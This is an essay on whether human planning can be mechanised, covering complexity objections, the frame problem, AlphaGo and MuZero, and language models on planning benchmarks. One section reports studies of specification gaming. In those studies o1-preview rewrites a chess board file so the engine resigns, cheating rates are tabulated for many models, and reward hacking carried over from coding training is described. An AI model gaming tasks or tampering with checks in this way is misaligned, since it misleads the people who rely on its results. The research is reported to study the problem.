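A worst-case result shows that no planner can solve every possible task quickly, unless PSPACE-complete problems are easier than computer scientists believe. It doesn't show how often the hard tasks occur. Directing aircraft on the ground at an airport, a domain in the 2004 planning competition, is PSPACE-complete in the worst case, but *Engineering Benchmarks for Planning* (2011) reports that automatic planners solved typical cases quite efficiently. The planners had much more difficulty with a domain about restoring power to an electricity network, although none of the competition's domains belongs to a harder complexity class than the airport one. Language models have since become competitive with specialised planners on some standard contest tasks.

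The result also applies to people. Bylander's paper opens with the point that "no intelligent creature has the time to perform intractable computations". The theorem can't prove that machines are unable to plan, because it would prove the same of humans, who evidently can. People must succeed by solving the tasks they usually meet, accepting imperfect plans and giving up on the rest, and a machine can do the same.

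*Structure and Complexity in Planning with Unary Operators* (2011) reports that Bylander attributed the success of practical planners to methods that exploit the peculiarities of each domain. He expected research on general planning to split into the study of many special kinds of planning, which programmers would then encode in one general system. This would be compatible with the possibility claim, but it gives less hope of a compact general method and counts against the idea that planning in different domains consists mostly of the same subproblems.

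### The frame problem

Another objection, the frame problem, concerns forecasting. John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes noticed it in 1969 when describing actions in formal logic. If a robot paints a block red, the block's colour changes, but no block moves. A person finds this too obvious to mention, but logic alone does not imply it. With 100 actions and 1,000 facts, a programmer might need nearly 100,000 statements about what does not change.

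STRIPS avoids the frame problem by assuming that anything an action's postconditions don't mention stays the same. This assumption fails when actions have indirect effects. If a robot moves a box with a cat inside to another room, the cat moves too, but a planner that lists only the box's new position will still record the cat in the old room. Logicians have since developed better methods, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* describes the technical problem as "more-or-less solved".

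Philosophers took up the broader problem of how a mind knows which of its many beliefs are relevant to an action without examining them all. In 1984 Daniel Dennett imagined a robot whose spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. Its designers build a second robot that works out every consequence of its actions. It has proved that moving the wagon won't change the colour of the walls, and is starting a proof about the turning of the wheels, when the bomb goes off. A third robot sits outside the room, listing thousands of things to ignore.

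This is a serious objection to a planner that draws conclusions one by one from a long list of sentences, but it doesn't show that machines can't judge relevance. A system that has learned from many examples can respond to the features that usually matter without first listing those that don't, just as a person reaches for an umbrella without considering the colour of the walls. Such a system will sometimes miss something important, as people do. Burke and Wills, for example, overlooked the possibility that a filling food might not nourish them. Human planning doesn't depend on perfect judgement of relevance, which may well be impossible.

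### Dreyfus on know-how

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus attacked the whole idea of GPS in a 1965 RAND paper, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, and later in his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972). He thought Newell and Simon had misread their own recordings. In one, a chess player notices that an opponent's rook is undefended, feels that there must be some way to exploit this, and only then begins to count out moves. GPS imitates the counting. Dreyfus argued that the more important part comes earlier, when the player sees where to look, and that nothing in the transcript suggests the player found that spot by searching through possibilities.

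Dreyfus held that most human skill doesn't consist of following rules. A learner driver may change gear at a certain speed, while an experienced driver goes by the feel and sound of the car and often can't state a rule that would reproduce the skill. According to Dreyfus, experts have stopped using the beginner's rules, even unconsciously, and instead recognise situations as similar to earlier ones. He thought this skill also depends on having a body, with needs that make some things matter more than others.

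Dreyfus's criticism of GPS was largely right. Its programmers supplied by hand the sense of what matters in a position that the chess player showed by noticing the rook. Researchers who tried to write down human know-how as explicit rules found it very hard to obtain enough of them. But Dreyfus's argument is directed at one way of building a machine. A neural network can learn to recognise promising situations from examples, without anyone stating the rules. It still follows rules of arithmetic at the lowest level, but these are not rules about rooks or gears. Similarly, a driver's neurons obey physical laws that the driver does not know.

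His argument therefore gives no reason to doubt that a machine could acquire know-how by learning. The point about bodies is harder to assess. A machine without a body may lack some of the experience people use to plan physical tasks, but engineers can give machines sensors and limbs.

### Landgrebe and Smith's argument from complex systems

The claim that general machine intelligence is impossible has current defenders, whose argument is meant to cover learning machines as well. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, summarise and defend the case from their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*. They argue as follows:

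1. Human intelligence is the behaviour of a complex system, a person in a natural and social environment.
2. Mathematics can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
3. Computers can only run mathematical models.
4. Therefore, no computer can reproduce human intelligence.

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity. Roughly, a process is ergodic if following one case for long enough gives the same average as looking at all possible cases at once. Landgrebe and Smith use a gamble from the physicist Ole Peters to explain how the two averages can differ. In each round, the gambler's wealth is multiplied by either 1.5 or 0.6, depending on the toss of a fair coin.

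The average of the two multipliers is 1.05, so average wealth grows by 5% a round. But a typical gambler wins about as often as they lose, and a win and a loss together multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, a decline of about 5% a round. If many people each start with $100, then after 100 rounds the expected average is about $13,000, but the typical gambler has about 52 cents. Only about 14% of gamblers are ahead, and a very few enormous winners account for the high average.

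Landgrebe and Smith connect this to machine learning. A learning system adjusts itself to reduce its average error on past examples. Its good results are guaranteed to continue, within statistical limits, only if future cases come from the same distribution, meaning each kind of case stays as likely as before. They argue that human life is non-ergodic, so the future will never match the training data.

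The gamble illustrates non-ergodicity well but this conclusion poorly. The coin never changes, so a learner that recorded a few hundred rounds would know the odds fairly well and could then plan. A gambler who stakes only a quarter of their wealth in each round multiplies the total by 1.125 or 0.9, and typically gains about 0.6% a round. A short program can find this policy, even though wealth remains non-ergodic. Averages are misleading in such a process, but a planner can learn which quantity to use instead.

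Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the gamble is simpler than real complex systems, which they say lack its recurrent patterns. Their argument therefore depends on how much regularity the world contains, and ergodicity doesn't determine that. A shop may close, a currency may collapse and a friend may behave out of character, but gravity, opening hours and the need for sleep are stable enough to plan around. The lack of a guarantee also doesn't make success impossible, since people have no guarantee that their experience will fit the future either.

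### The argument from the physical brain

The usual reply to claims that human planning cannot be mechanised is that the brain is a physical system governed by laws, and a powerful enough computer could simulate any such system. The claim about simulation is a version of the Church–Turing–Deutsch principle, which the physicist David Deutsch stated in terms of a quantum computer. If the principle is true, a computer could in theory do whatever a brain does.

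Landgrebe and Smith are materialists and accept that the mind is physical, but they reply that the principle is an unproved conjecture. Even if it is true, they argue, a simulation would need the right equations and the exact starting state of roughly 10²⁶ interacting particles and their surroundings, and nobody could obtain these. They add that a perfect simulation of one brain would still not predict the open world around it.

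The first answer is correct, so the argument from physics is not a proof. The second is a good reason not to expect anyone to build a general planner by copying a brain particle by particle. But a brain's exact state changes with every meal and night's sleep, and the person can still plan a trip the next morning, so the details that matter for planning must be much coarser than the positions of particles. Landgrebe and Smith point out that drugs and partial damage can badly impair the mind, but this shows only that some changes matter.

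The third answer is too strict. A simulated person might be unable to predict the world, but real people cannot predict it either. If the simulation planned a journey as well as the person it was modelled on, it would be a general planner by any ordinary standard.

A machine doesn't have to copy a brain to plan. In the second step of their argument, Landgrebe and Smith grant that people can model complex systems partially and for limited purposes, which leaves room for other methods. A plan to buy milk needs only a partial model that includes the shop's opening hours but not the thoughts of everyone in the queue.

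### How people manage without an exact model

People plan in the same unpredictable world. Landgrebe and Smith accept this, and define intelligence as the brain's ability to respond adequately to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation". But natural selection prepared human brains in past environments, and each person adds years of experience and teaching. All of this preparation comes from a past that differs from the future. If learning from such a past could not produce adequate responses to new situations, people could not respond adequately either.

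They could answer that the brain responds directly, as a river reaches the sea without calculating a route, while a computer can only run a mathematical model. This position is coherent, but they would need to explain why no computation could produce equally adequate responses by other means. Their evidence that nobody can write down a complete model of the brain does not explain this. And if the difference lies in computation itself, engineers could in principle build a machine that is not a digital computer, perhaps from artificial neurons, and it would still satisfy the possibility claim.

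Much like Dreyfus, Landgrebe and Smith also appeal to practical intelligence, which works below the level of consciousness. They argue that nobody could ever supply training data for it. But a machine with sensors can learn such skills without anyone writing them down, by acting, recording what happens and learning from the result, roughly as a child learns to catch a ball.

### Benchmarks and the evidence of 2026

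If theory doesn't rule out general machines, how machines actually perform matters more. Landgrebe and Smith argue that the standard evidence, rising benchmark scores, is unreliable. Their main example is SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems on which the best systems scored nearly 80%. OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026, after examining 138 problems that a strong model did not solve consistently and finding serious flaws in 59.4% of them. Models from several developers could also reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, which suggests that those solutions had been in their training data.

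A replacement, SWE-bench Pro, used some code that was not publicly available. Leading models scored about 23% on it when it came out, while similar models scored over 70% on the older test. Landgrebe and Smith rightly warn that the new problems were also longer and harder. They add other cases, such as companies that privately tested many versions of a model on a public leaderboard and published only the best result. These cases all illustrate Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target.

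This is a strong criticism of particular scores, but some of the flawed tests in OpenAI's audit made the models look worse by rejecting correct solutions. Landgrebe and Smith say that bad benchmarks don't prove machines incapable. But they predict that tests that developers keep hidden, renew continually and protect from optimisation will show that machines can't cope with sequences "absent from their training material".

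As evidence that this is already happening, they cite *The Illusion of Thinking*, a 2025 study by Parshin Shojaee and colleagues. It tested language models on puzzles that included the Tower of Hanoi, where their accuracy collapsed as the number of disks grew. But the Tower of Hanoi and its solution appear in many textbooks, so the models failed because the solutions were long, with 1,023 moves for ten disks, and not because the puzzle was new to them. GPS, which had no training material, could in principle have followed its method through all 1,023 moves.

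New problems are a better test of the prediction, and in 2026 the results went against it. The best models scored close to perfect on ARC-AGI-3, whose environments are designed to be unfamiliar. Landgrebe and Smith could object that this benchmark also became a target, since developers may have practised on similar environments. But in the autumn of 2026, AI systems also proved several mathematical conjectures that had been open for decades. The objection doesn't apply to these proofs, because nobody had a solution that could leak into the training data. The proofs also contradict Roitblat's claim that current models could not solve problems that require insight unless people had already published the answer.

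Landgrebe and Smith could still say that mathematics and small games have fixed rules, while their main claim concerns open environments whose rules keep changing. The results of 2026 don't refute that claim directly. A machine that ran a business for several years through changes in its market, its staff and the law might refute it. But their prediction about unseen material failed, and that was the part of the theory that researchers could test soon.

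### What the objections leave of the possibility claim

The objections all challenge the possibility claim's assumption that a machine could reproduce or replace whatever human brains do when they plan. The complexity of planning limits people and machines alike. The frame problem and Dreyfus's account of know-how are good reasons not to build a planner out of hand-written rules, but learning systems don't rely on such rules. Landgrebe and Smith show that nobody is likely to obtain an exact model of a brain or of its environment, but people plan without either.

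None of them identifies a step in planning that a brain can perform and a machine can't. GPS could search for a solution but couldn't define the problem, and for decades defining problems looked like such a step. Machines can now do some of it. The physical argument isn't a proof, because it relies on a conjecture, but together with this record it makes it very probable that human planning can be mechanised. That remains an inference until a single machine plans reliably in as many domains as a person does.

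## AlphaGo: planning that stays inside one game

GPS could attempt many kinds of puzzle but failed on large ones. By contrast, AlphaGo, a program that Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, planned superbly within that game but couldn't plan anything else. In October 2015 it beat the European champion, Fan Hui, five games to none, and in March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, four games to one.

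In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang et al., 2016) gives figures of about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game. That makes roughly 10³⁶⁰ possible sequences, compared with about 10¹²³ in chess. No computer can examine them all, so AlphaGo concentrates on promising moves and estimates who is winning long before the game ends.

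### How AlphaGo chooses a move

AlphaGo has one neural network for each of these jobs. The policy network gives every legal move a probability. Silver and colleagues trained it on 30 million positions from games that people had played online, until it predicted the human player's move 57% of the time. The value network estimates who will win from a given position. When they trained it on whole human games, it memorised the results, because successive positions differ by only one stone and share a winner. Its error was twice as large on new positions as on familiar ones. They solved this by training it on 30 million positions, each from a different game that the program had played against itself.

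The policy network gives AlphaGo what Dreyfus thought GPS lacked, a sense of where to look. A version of the network improved through self-play won 85% of its games against Pachi, then the strongest open-source Go program, without looking ahead. So part of AlphaGo's strength comes from trained recognition, and search adds to it.

The search consists of many simulations. Each starts from the current position and follows a line of moves for both players until it reaches a position the program has not yet evaluated. AlphaGo then averages two estimates of that position, one from the value network and one from quickly playing the game out with a cruder policy. It uses the average to update the record of every move along the line.

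At each step of a simulation, AlphaGo follows the move with the highest score:

score = Q + c × P × √(total visits) ÷ (1 + N).

- Q is the average result of earlier simulations that used this move.
- P is the probability that the policy network gives the move.
- N is the number of earlier simulations that used the move, and "total visits" adds up N for all the moves available in the position.
- c is a constant that sets how much the program explores.

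Q is higher for moves that have worked well so far, and choosing those moves is what computer scientists call exploiting. The rest of the formula is a bonus for exploring moves that look plausible but have rarely been tried. Suppose a position has three reasonable moves and 100 earlier simulations have passed through it. Results run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win, and c is 1.25.

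| Move | Q | P | N | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.55 | 0.60 | 74 | 0.10 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.52 | 0.30 | 24 | 0.15 | **0.67** |
| C | 0.20 | 0.10 | 2 | 0.42 | 0.62 |

The next simulation follows B, although A has the better average, because the program has examined B much less. Suppose this simulation finds a strong reply for the opponent and returns only 0.02. B's average falls to 0.50 and its score to about 0.645, so the simulation after that follows A. As visits accumulate, the bonuses shrink and the averages matter more. When time runs out, AlphaGo plays the move with the most visits, because a high average over two or three visits may be luck, but a move collects hundreds of visits only if it keeps doing well.

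This is planning in the full sense, and AlphaGo does it efficiently, evaluating thousands of times fewer positions against Fan Hui than Deep Blue did against Kasparov. But it forecasts only what will happen in a game of Go.

### From one game to sixty

DeepMind's next programs relied less on human knowledge. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaZero, which learned Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) without any human games. It began with random moves, played against itself, and trained a single network to predict both the moves its search selected and the result of the game. A better network improved the search, which in turn gave the network better moves to learn from.

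The strongest chess programs had depended on decades of hand-tuned rules about features such as pawns and king safety. AlphaZero overtook one of the best of them, Stockfish, after four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips. In a 100-game match, it won 28, drew 72 and lost none. It examined 80,000 positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million.

AlphaZero still needed the rules, because its search used them to work out what each move would do, but MuZero did without them. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou et al., 2019) describes three functions that MuZero learns together. The first turns the board or screen into a set of numbers. The second takes those numbers and a possible action, and predicts the next set of numbers and any points scored. The third estimates which action to take and how well the game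 will go. MuZero can therefore search through predicted futures without a simulator. The numbers only need to include what helps to predict points, good actions and results, rather than everything on the screen.

MuZero matched AlphaZero at all three board games, and the same method learned 57 Atari video games, beating the previous best program in 42 of them. Planning helped less in these games than in Go. Searching beyond about 100 simulations per move didn't help, and MuZero also played well when it played the policy's first choice without searching. Schrittwieser and colleagues suggest that during training the policy had already learned what searching would add. A high Atari score is therefore weak evidence that the program is looking ahead while it plays.

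The learning procedure in these programs became general, but the knowledge it produced did not. Silver and colleagues trained a separate copy of AlphaZero for each game, and the textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network trained on shogi can't play Go well. A person who knows shogi and takes up chess already understands threats, sacrifices and tempo, whereas AlphaZero started again from random moves.

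Yudkowsky and Soares, in *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, nevertheless count the step from Go to chess and Atari as a real gain in generality, but point out that these algorithms "still couldn't fetch milk from the store". The step is some evidence for shared subproblems, because one procedure replaced much chess-specific knowledge. But the sixty games also share features that errands lack. Each has a fixed set of actions and a clear score, and a computer can restart it freely.

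Learning by playing relies heavily on being able to restart games quickly and easily. AlphaZero played 21 million games to learn Go, and MuZero trained on the equivalent of more than ten years of continuous play for a single Atari game. If a program had to learn how a bad night affects a Go champion by the same method, 21 million matches at one a day would take over 57,000 years. A machine that plans around people has to learn about them from far fewer trials, or from what others have written down.

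### The midnight phone call

Arbital uses AlphaGo to illustrate what cross-domain planning would add. Suppose a general agent has to get a certain Go board into a winning position. It might learn that a human chooses the opposing moves, that humans play worse after too little sleep, that a ringing phone wakes them, and that some internet services can place calls. It could then plan to call its opponent during the night before the match.

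AlphaGo could not have found this plan with any amount of computing power. With more, it would have searched more sequences of Go moves, but placing a call was not among its actions, and nothing in its networks represented a person, a phone or a night. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon have asked, for similar reasons, how a chess program could ever act outside the game.

The example depends on a distinction between the logical game of Go, in which only moves affect the result, and an actual game between two players in a particular place. The final position in an actual game also depends on the prize money that motivates the human player, the car that brings them to the venue, and whether anything disturbs their sleep. An agent that understands these causes has many more ways to affect the result, but also many more ways to go wrong. For example, knowing how phones work won't help it wake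 the player with a call if it doesn't know that people sleep.

Such a plan can easily fail. Suppose the agent would beat a rested opponent 60% of the time and a tired one 70%, and the call has a 50% chance of ruining the opponent's sleep. Calling then raises the agent's chance of winning from 60% to 65%. But if the organisers would disqualify the agent for calling, the plan lowers its chance of winning when the risk of discovery exceeds about 8%. An agent that had learned about phones and sleep but not about tournament officials would miss the main reason not to call.

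The thought experiment is about what a general agent could work out, and it doesn't establish that the agent would make the call. An agent that preferred a fair win to an unfair one could know the same things and still reject the plan. Arbital's agent considers the call because its task is defined only by the final state of the board.

Yudkowsky's example reverses the roles, because Kasparov, the human, is the one who can act outside the game by kicking Deep Blue off the table. Deep Blue could not have responded, but Lee Sedol could have turned off the phone, slept late or complained to the organisers. Acting outside the game gives a planner a decisive advantage only over an opponent that can't do the same.

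### Language models against a chess engine

General-purpose language models have almost the reverse of AlphaZero's abilities. They have learned about phones, sleep, tournaments and computers from text, but they play chess much less well than specialists. In *Language Models that Play Chess and Explain Their Moves* (2026), a language model built for chess was rated more than 450 points above a Gemini model and more than 600 above a model called Sol, for expected win rates of about 95% and 97%. A general model that faces a strong chess program is therefore in something like Kasparov's position, because it is likely to lose the game but has learned that the game is only part of the situation.

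Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested what models do in this position (*Demonstrating specification gaming in reasoning models*, 2025). Specification gaming means satisfying the wording of a task in a way its author did not intend. The researchers told each model to beat a powerful chess engine and gave it a scratchpad for its reasoning. The model could enter moves through a command line (Fortune, 2025), which can also give access to files.

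Schneier on Security's *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025) recounts a game in which OpenAI's o1-preview was losing. The model wrote that its task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then altered the computer's record of the pieces' positions to give itself a dominant position, and the opposing engine resigned. Over hundreds of trials in January and February 2025, o1-preview tried to cheat, successfully or not, in 37% and DeepSeek's R1 in 11%. According to Fortune, other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried to cheat when researchers prompted them.

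This is a step beyond AlphaGo. The model planned to use the files on a computer to affect the engine's assessment of the game and make it resign, which took knowledge of both computers and chess. But this plan is much shorter than the plan to make a phone call. The model was already using the command line to move its pieces, so the tool it needed was in front of it, as the keys were in front of Julia the chimpanzee. It didn't have to find a phone number or discover that people sleep.

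Critics of the experiment objected that changing a game file isn't always cheating. A programmer might do the same thing to check that an engine resigns properly. A model with access to the files and an instruction to win may treat the task as a puzzle with an unconventional answer. This objection is serious for judging whether the models are dishonest or how strongly they pursue winning. It matters less for judging their planning, because a plan to win a game by editing the computer's files crosses domains whether or not anyone permitted the edit.

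### Later tests

How often models cheat at chess depends heavily on how the task is worded. In a newer chess test, Dean Valentine found that recent models still exploit simple variants of the 2025 tests. Valentine's prompt asked models to beat the best chess algorithms. Phan, Yang and colleagues (2026) replicated this test in *CheatBench*. When they changed one sentence to ask for a demonstration of chess ability with other players, the rate of cheating fell sharply. The models apparently took the first request to be about the result and the second to be about how they achieved it.

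Phan and colleagues also built their own tests, in which they tried to make clear that the user expects honest work. In one category, a model plays chess or Go from a favourable position against another model, and a planted clue reveals an engine the first model could consult. In another, the model writes a story for an interviewer, and a clue reveals another candidate's story. The table gives the percentage of attempts in which each model tried to cheat.

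| Model | Chess and Go | Creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 2 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 25 | 35 |
| Kimi K3 | 34 | 80 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | 50 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 82 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 93 | 100 |
| Grok 4.7 | 100 | 100 |

The behaviour persisted after 2025 and also occurs outside chess. How often a model cheated varied with the task and with the software connecting it to its tools. DeepSeek V4 Pro never cheated at the board games but always did in the writing task, while Muse Spark cheated in half of the games and never in the writing task. When the researchers replaced the developer's software with a general-purpose alternative, Muse Spark's rate in the games rose from 50% to 94%, whereas Kimi K3's fell from about 31% to 14% on the runs they compared.

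Knowledge of the outside world doesn't lead a model to plan beyond the game when it has no means of carrying out such plans. *TextCraft* (2026) describes a strategy game for language models and reports an audit of 270 games by the three best players. Two leading models did the audit with the help of scripted checks. They found no case of a player exploiting the game's software, and none of the 19,925 attack orders was aimed at a target that the player couldn't see. The players presumably knew about the world outside the game, but like AlphaGo they had no way to act in it. They could only send orders to their units, and they could not read the game's code.

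### Plans or programming habits

A model could also tamper with a chess game without planning to do so in any interesting sense. Developers train language models on huge numbers of programming tasks and use automatic tests to decide whether each solution earns a reward. If a model earns rewards for getting past the tests instead of solving the problem, training strengthens that behaviour. A chess game run through a command line looks a lot like a programming task. The model might inspect and change the relevant files because doing so has earned rewards before, much as Lind's simulated raven picks up the stone because the stone has led to food.

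*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It compares four models before and after reinforcement learning that taught them to reason through problems. The training raised the rate of specification gaming in all four, by between 32% and 170%. On average, the rate rose by 301% in settings that involved coding and by 43% in the others. The models had all practised on maths and coding problems, so habits from training would explain the much larger increase in coding. Claude Sonnet 3.7 also gamed specifications by writing code that handled only the particular cases in a test, and Anthropic has attributed this partly to rewards for doing so in training.

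Habits explain the smaller increase less well. One setting without coding was a sales job in which a model could reach its quota only by recording invalid sales, which isn't much like editing a test. The habit may have been broad enough to cover it, or the training may have improved the models' general ability to see what would produce a high score. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues can't separate these explanations. They also note that the models had become more competent, and that some earlier versions couldn't get far enough in the harder tasks to exploit them.

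The effect of longer reasoning offers a further clue. If gaming the task is a reflex, more reasoning might give a model a chance to reconsider. If it is a deliberate plan, more reasoning should help the model find one. All six models tested gamed the task more often with high reasoning effort than with low, but the error bars overlapped for three of them, and every model gamed it less often with high effort in at least one setting. These results suggest planning but don't rule out habit.

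Phan and colleagues' clues make the distinction harder to draw because they lead the model towards the shortcut. A better test would resemble the one for New Caledonian crows, in which the useful tool changed from one trial to the next. The familiar trick with files would be unavailable, and the only other way to win would depend on something unrelated to programming, such as a tournament rule about late arrivals. If a model found and used it on the first attempt, without a hint, its success would be hard to explain by habits from programming tasks.

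## Language models in planning contests: planning ability without human methods

Planning is easier to tell from habit when a tester writes down every rule. In the tasks that computer scientists use to compare planning programs, each action has stated preconditions and effects, so a simple checker can verify a plan step by step. Testers can also rename everything in a task to check whether a system relies on familiar words. Language models failed such tests almost completely in 2023, but by 2026 the best matched specialised planners. Studies of their reasoning suggest they don't plan as people do, which affects how much anyone can infer about machines from human planning.

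### Blocks with misleading names

Valmeekam, Kambhampati and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-4 on 600 block-stacking tasks in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, and it solved 210. They then changed the words but kept the same rules. Picking up a block became "attack", unstacking one became "feast", and being on the table became "planet". GPT-4 solved one of the 600 tasks in this form, and none when the names were random.

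The new names don't affect a program that works from the rules, so GPT-4 had apparently relied on its familiarity with text about stacking blocks. An updated version of *PlanBench* (2022), the test set behind these experiments, concludes that GPT-4's earlier success was "more likely due to pattern matching rather than reasoning". A year later, *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) reported that the best model without special training in reasoning solved 62.6% of the ordinary tasks. These were small problems, with at most five blocks, that could be solved in 16 steps or fewer.

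### Eight domains and 360 new tasks

In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set much harder tasks. They took eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition and generated 45 new tasks in each to reduce the risk that a model had seen the answers. Some of the block tasks have hundreds of blocks and plans of more than 1,000 steps.

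Each model received the rules and the task in PDDL, the standard language for planning problems, along with two solved examples from other domains and a list of common mistakes. It had to write a plan without tools, and a program checked whether the plan worked. Any valid plan counted, however long. The models competed against three classical planners, which are programs that search through possible situations. Each planner had 30 minutes and 8 GiB of memory per task. The strongest was Scorpion Maidu, which had won one of the competition's tracks. The table shows how many tasks each system solved.

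| Domain (45 tasks each) | Scorpion Maidu | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3.1 Pro, names disguised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking blocks | 29 | 21 | 34 | 31 |
| Making snacks for children | 23 | 38 | 44 | 40 |
| Painting floor tiles | 21 | 10 | 25 | 18 |
| Running lifts | 45 | 35 | 36 | 35 |
| Directing planetary rovers | 31 | 14 | 16 | 15 |
| Pushing boxes (Sokoban) | 22 | 15 | 15 | 14 |
| Tightening nuts with spanners | 30 | 45 | 45 | 44 |
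| Delivering packages | 33 | 27 | 30 | 34 |
| **All 360 tasks** | **234** | **205** | **245** | **231** |

GPT-3.5 solved none of the 360 tasks and GPT-4.1 solved 20. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement over both mainly to its training on problems that require reasoning. Planning is intractable in the worst case for both people and machines, so solving over two-thirds of such large tasks is impressive.

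Gemini's narrow lead depends on which domains the contest included. It solved 36 more tasks than Scorpion Maidu in the snack and spanner domains, where plans repeat the same few actions, but 34 fewer in the lift, rover, Sokoban and delivery domains. The comparison still overturns the earlier finding that language models can't plan, because Gemini solved some tasks in every domain. It did so with one network, whereas AlphaZero needed a separately trained copy for each board game.

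Corrêa and colleagues also replaced every name with a random string. This doesn't affect classical planners, but GPT-5 solved 152 tasks instead of 205, and DeepSeek-R1 solved 93 instead of 157. Gemini solved only 14 fewer, though it wrote much more reasoning and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536 tokens (words or parts of words).

The reasoning that Gemini shows its users revealed that it consistently recognised the disguised block, floor-tile, Sokoban and delivery domains from their structure, for instance by noticing a grid in which something pushes something else. It may therefore have drawn on similar tasks from its training. But it never recognised the other four domains. Disguising the tasks lowered its score by seven in both groups, from 104 to 97 in the domains it recognised and from 141 to 134 in those it didn't, so recognition can't explain most of its success.

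The language models used far more computing power to get these results. The classical planners ran on a single processor core and typically took seconds on the tasks they solved, whereas DeepSeek-R1 alone needs more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. The classical planners would probably have won if every system had been limited to the same amount of electricity.

Later results are uneven. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that on 600 of the small block tasks with disguised names, Claude 4.6 solved 60.5% and GPT-5.2 only 6.2% when planning directly. The older GPT-5 had solved 12 of the 45 disguised block tasks in the contest, which were much harder overall. GPT-5.2's low score therefore probably reflects the prompt or the amount of reasoning more than the model's ability. The best models of late 2026 are newer than any of these, and their near-perfect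 scores on ARC-AGI-3 suggest that they would do better.

### Losing count in a corridor

Models that can write very long plans sometimes fail at tasks that people find trivial. In *SokoBench*, Monti, Nicolini and colleagues (2026) reduced Sokoban to a straight corridor with a player at one end, a goal at the other and a box in between. The player only has to walk straight ahead and push the box to the goal. DeepSeek-R1, GPT-5-mini and GPT-oss-120B solved short corridors but became unreliable when the solution took more than about 25 to 30 moves.

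Monti and colleagues attribute the failures to miscounting. If a model has a small chance p of losing count at each square, its chance of getting a corridor of n squares exactly right is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 2%, that chance is 60% for 25 squares, 36% for 50 and 13% for 100.

This explanation also reconciles the failure with the contest, where GPT-5 wrote a valid lift plan of 1,729 steps. PDDL gives every floor and passenger a name, so a model can refer to each one in turn. The corridor is a row of identical characters, and the model has to know how many there are.

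Access to a classical planner helped GPT-5-mini only a little with the corridors, even though the model then only had to describe the puzzle and the planner would find the moves. Most of the failures came from descriptions that the planner could parse but that didn't match the map, often because they made the corridor too short. GPS had needed people to define its problems, and here too it was easier to automate the search than to automate an accurate description of the problem.

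### How far ahead people look

A successful plan doesn't reveal how the planner found it. Researchers have studied this in four-in-a-row, a game played on a board with four rows and nine columns. Two players take turns placing a piece on any empty square, and the first to get four in a line wins. The rules are simple, but the game has about 12 quadrillion unfinished positions.

Nobody can watch a person think ahead, so van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023), in *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, inferred it from the moves. They wrote a program that plays as they think people do:

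1. It gives a position a quick score by counting features such as three pieces in a row.
2. It explores the most promising continuations and drops those that look bad.
3. It sometimes overlooks a feature, as an inattentive player would.

They then adjusted the program's settings for each person to predict that person's moves as well as possible. The person's planning depth is the length of the best line of play the adjusted program finds, counting both players' moves.

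The program predicted about 41% of people's moves, far more than chance. It also partly predicted how long they would think and which squares they would look at, although it had not been fitted to either. When 30 observers tried to tell its games from human ones, they were right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing.

The estimated planning depth was between four and six moves and rose with practice. Thirty people who played five sessions gained 90 rating points on average. Van Opheusden and colleagues attribute 36 of these points to deeper planning and 46 to fewer lapses of attention.

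The trend is more reliable than the estimated planning depth. Most players say they look less far ahead than the estimate, and earlier studies also found lower figures. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that only the first few moves of such a plan are concrete. Their program also often keeps searching after its decision is settled, and a version that stops earlier gives lower estimates.

People also vary how far ahead they plan. *Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* grouped gem-collecting puzzles by how many steps ahead a solver has to look, from one to eight. In each group, the program that looked exactly as far ahead as the puzzles required best matched people's initial plans.

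### Moves that models foresee but don't use

In *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) had 27 language models play four-in-a-row in a tournament of 1,404 games. For 14 of the models, they could read all the reasoning each model wrote before each move. They used GPT-5 to turn each text into a tree of the moves the model considered and the replies to them. In a sample of 140 texts, a human reader agreed with GPT-5 about the depth of the tree in 98.6% of cases.

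The longest line in a text averaged 1.78 moves, compared with four to six for people. The averages for individual models ranged from 1.00 to 3.48. Models that considered more first moves won more often, but after Chen and colleagues controlled for this, looking further ahead had no detectable effect on how often they won.

They then asked whether the deeper moves influenced a model's choice. Suppose a player can play move A or move B. Move A makes three in a row, but the opponent can block it and create two threats with one reply. Move B is solid but less ambitious. Higher scores are better for the player.

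| First move | Score straight after the move | Scores after the opponent's two possible replies | Score after the opponent's best reply |
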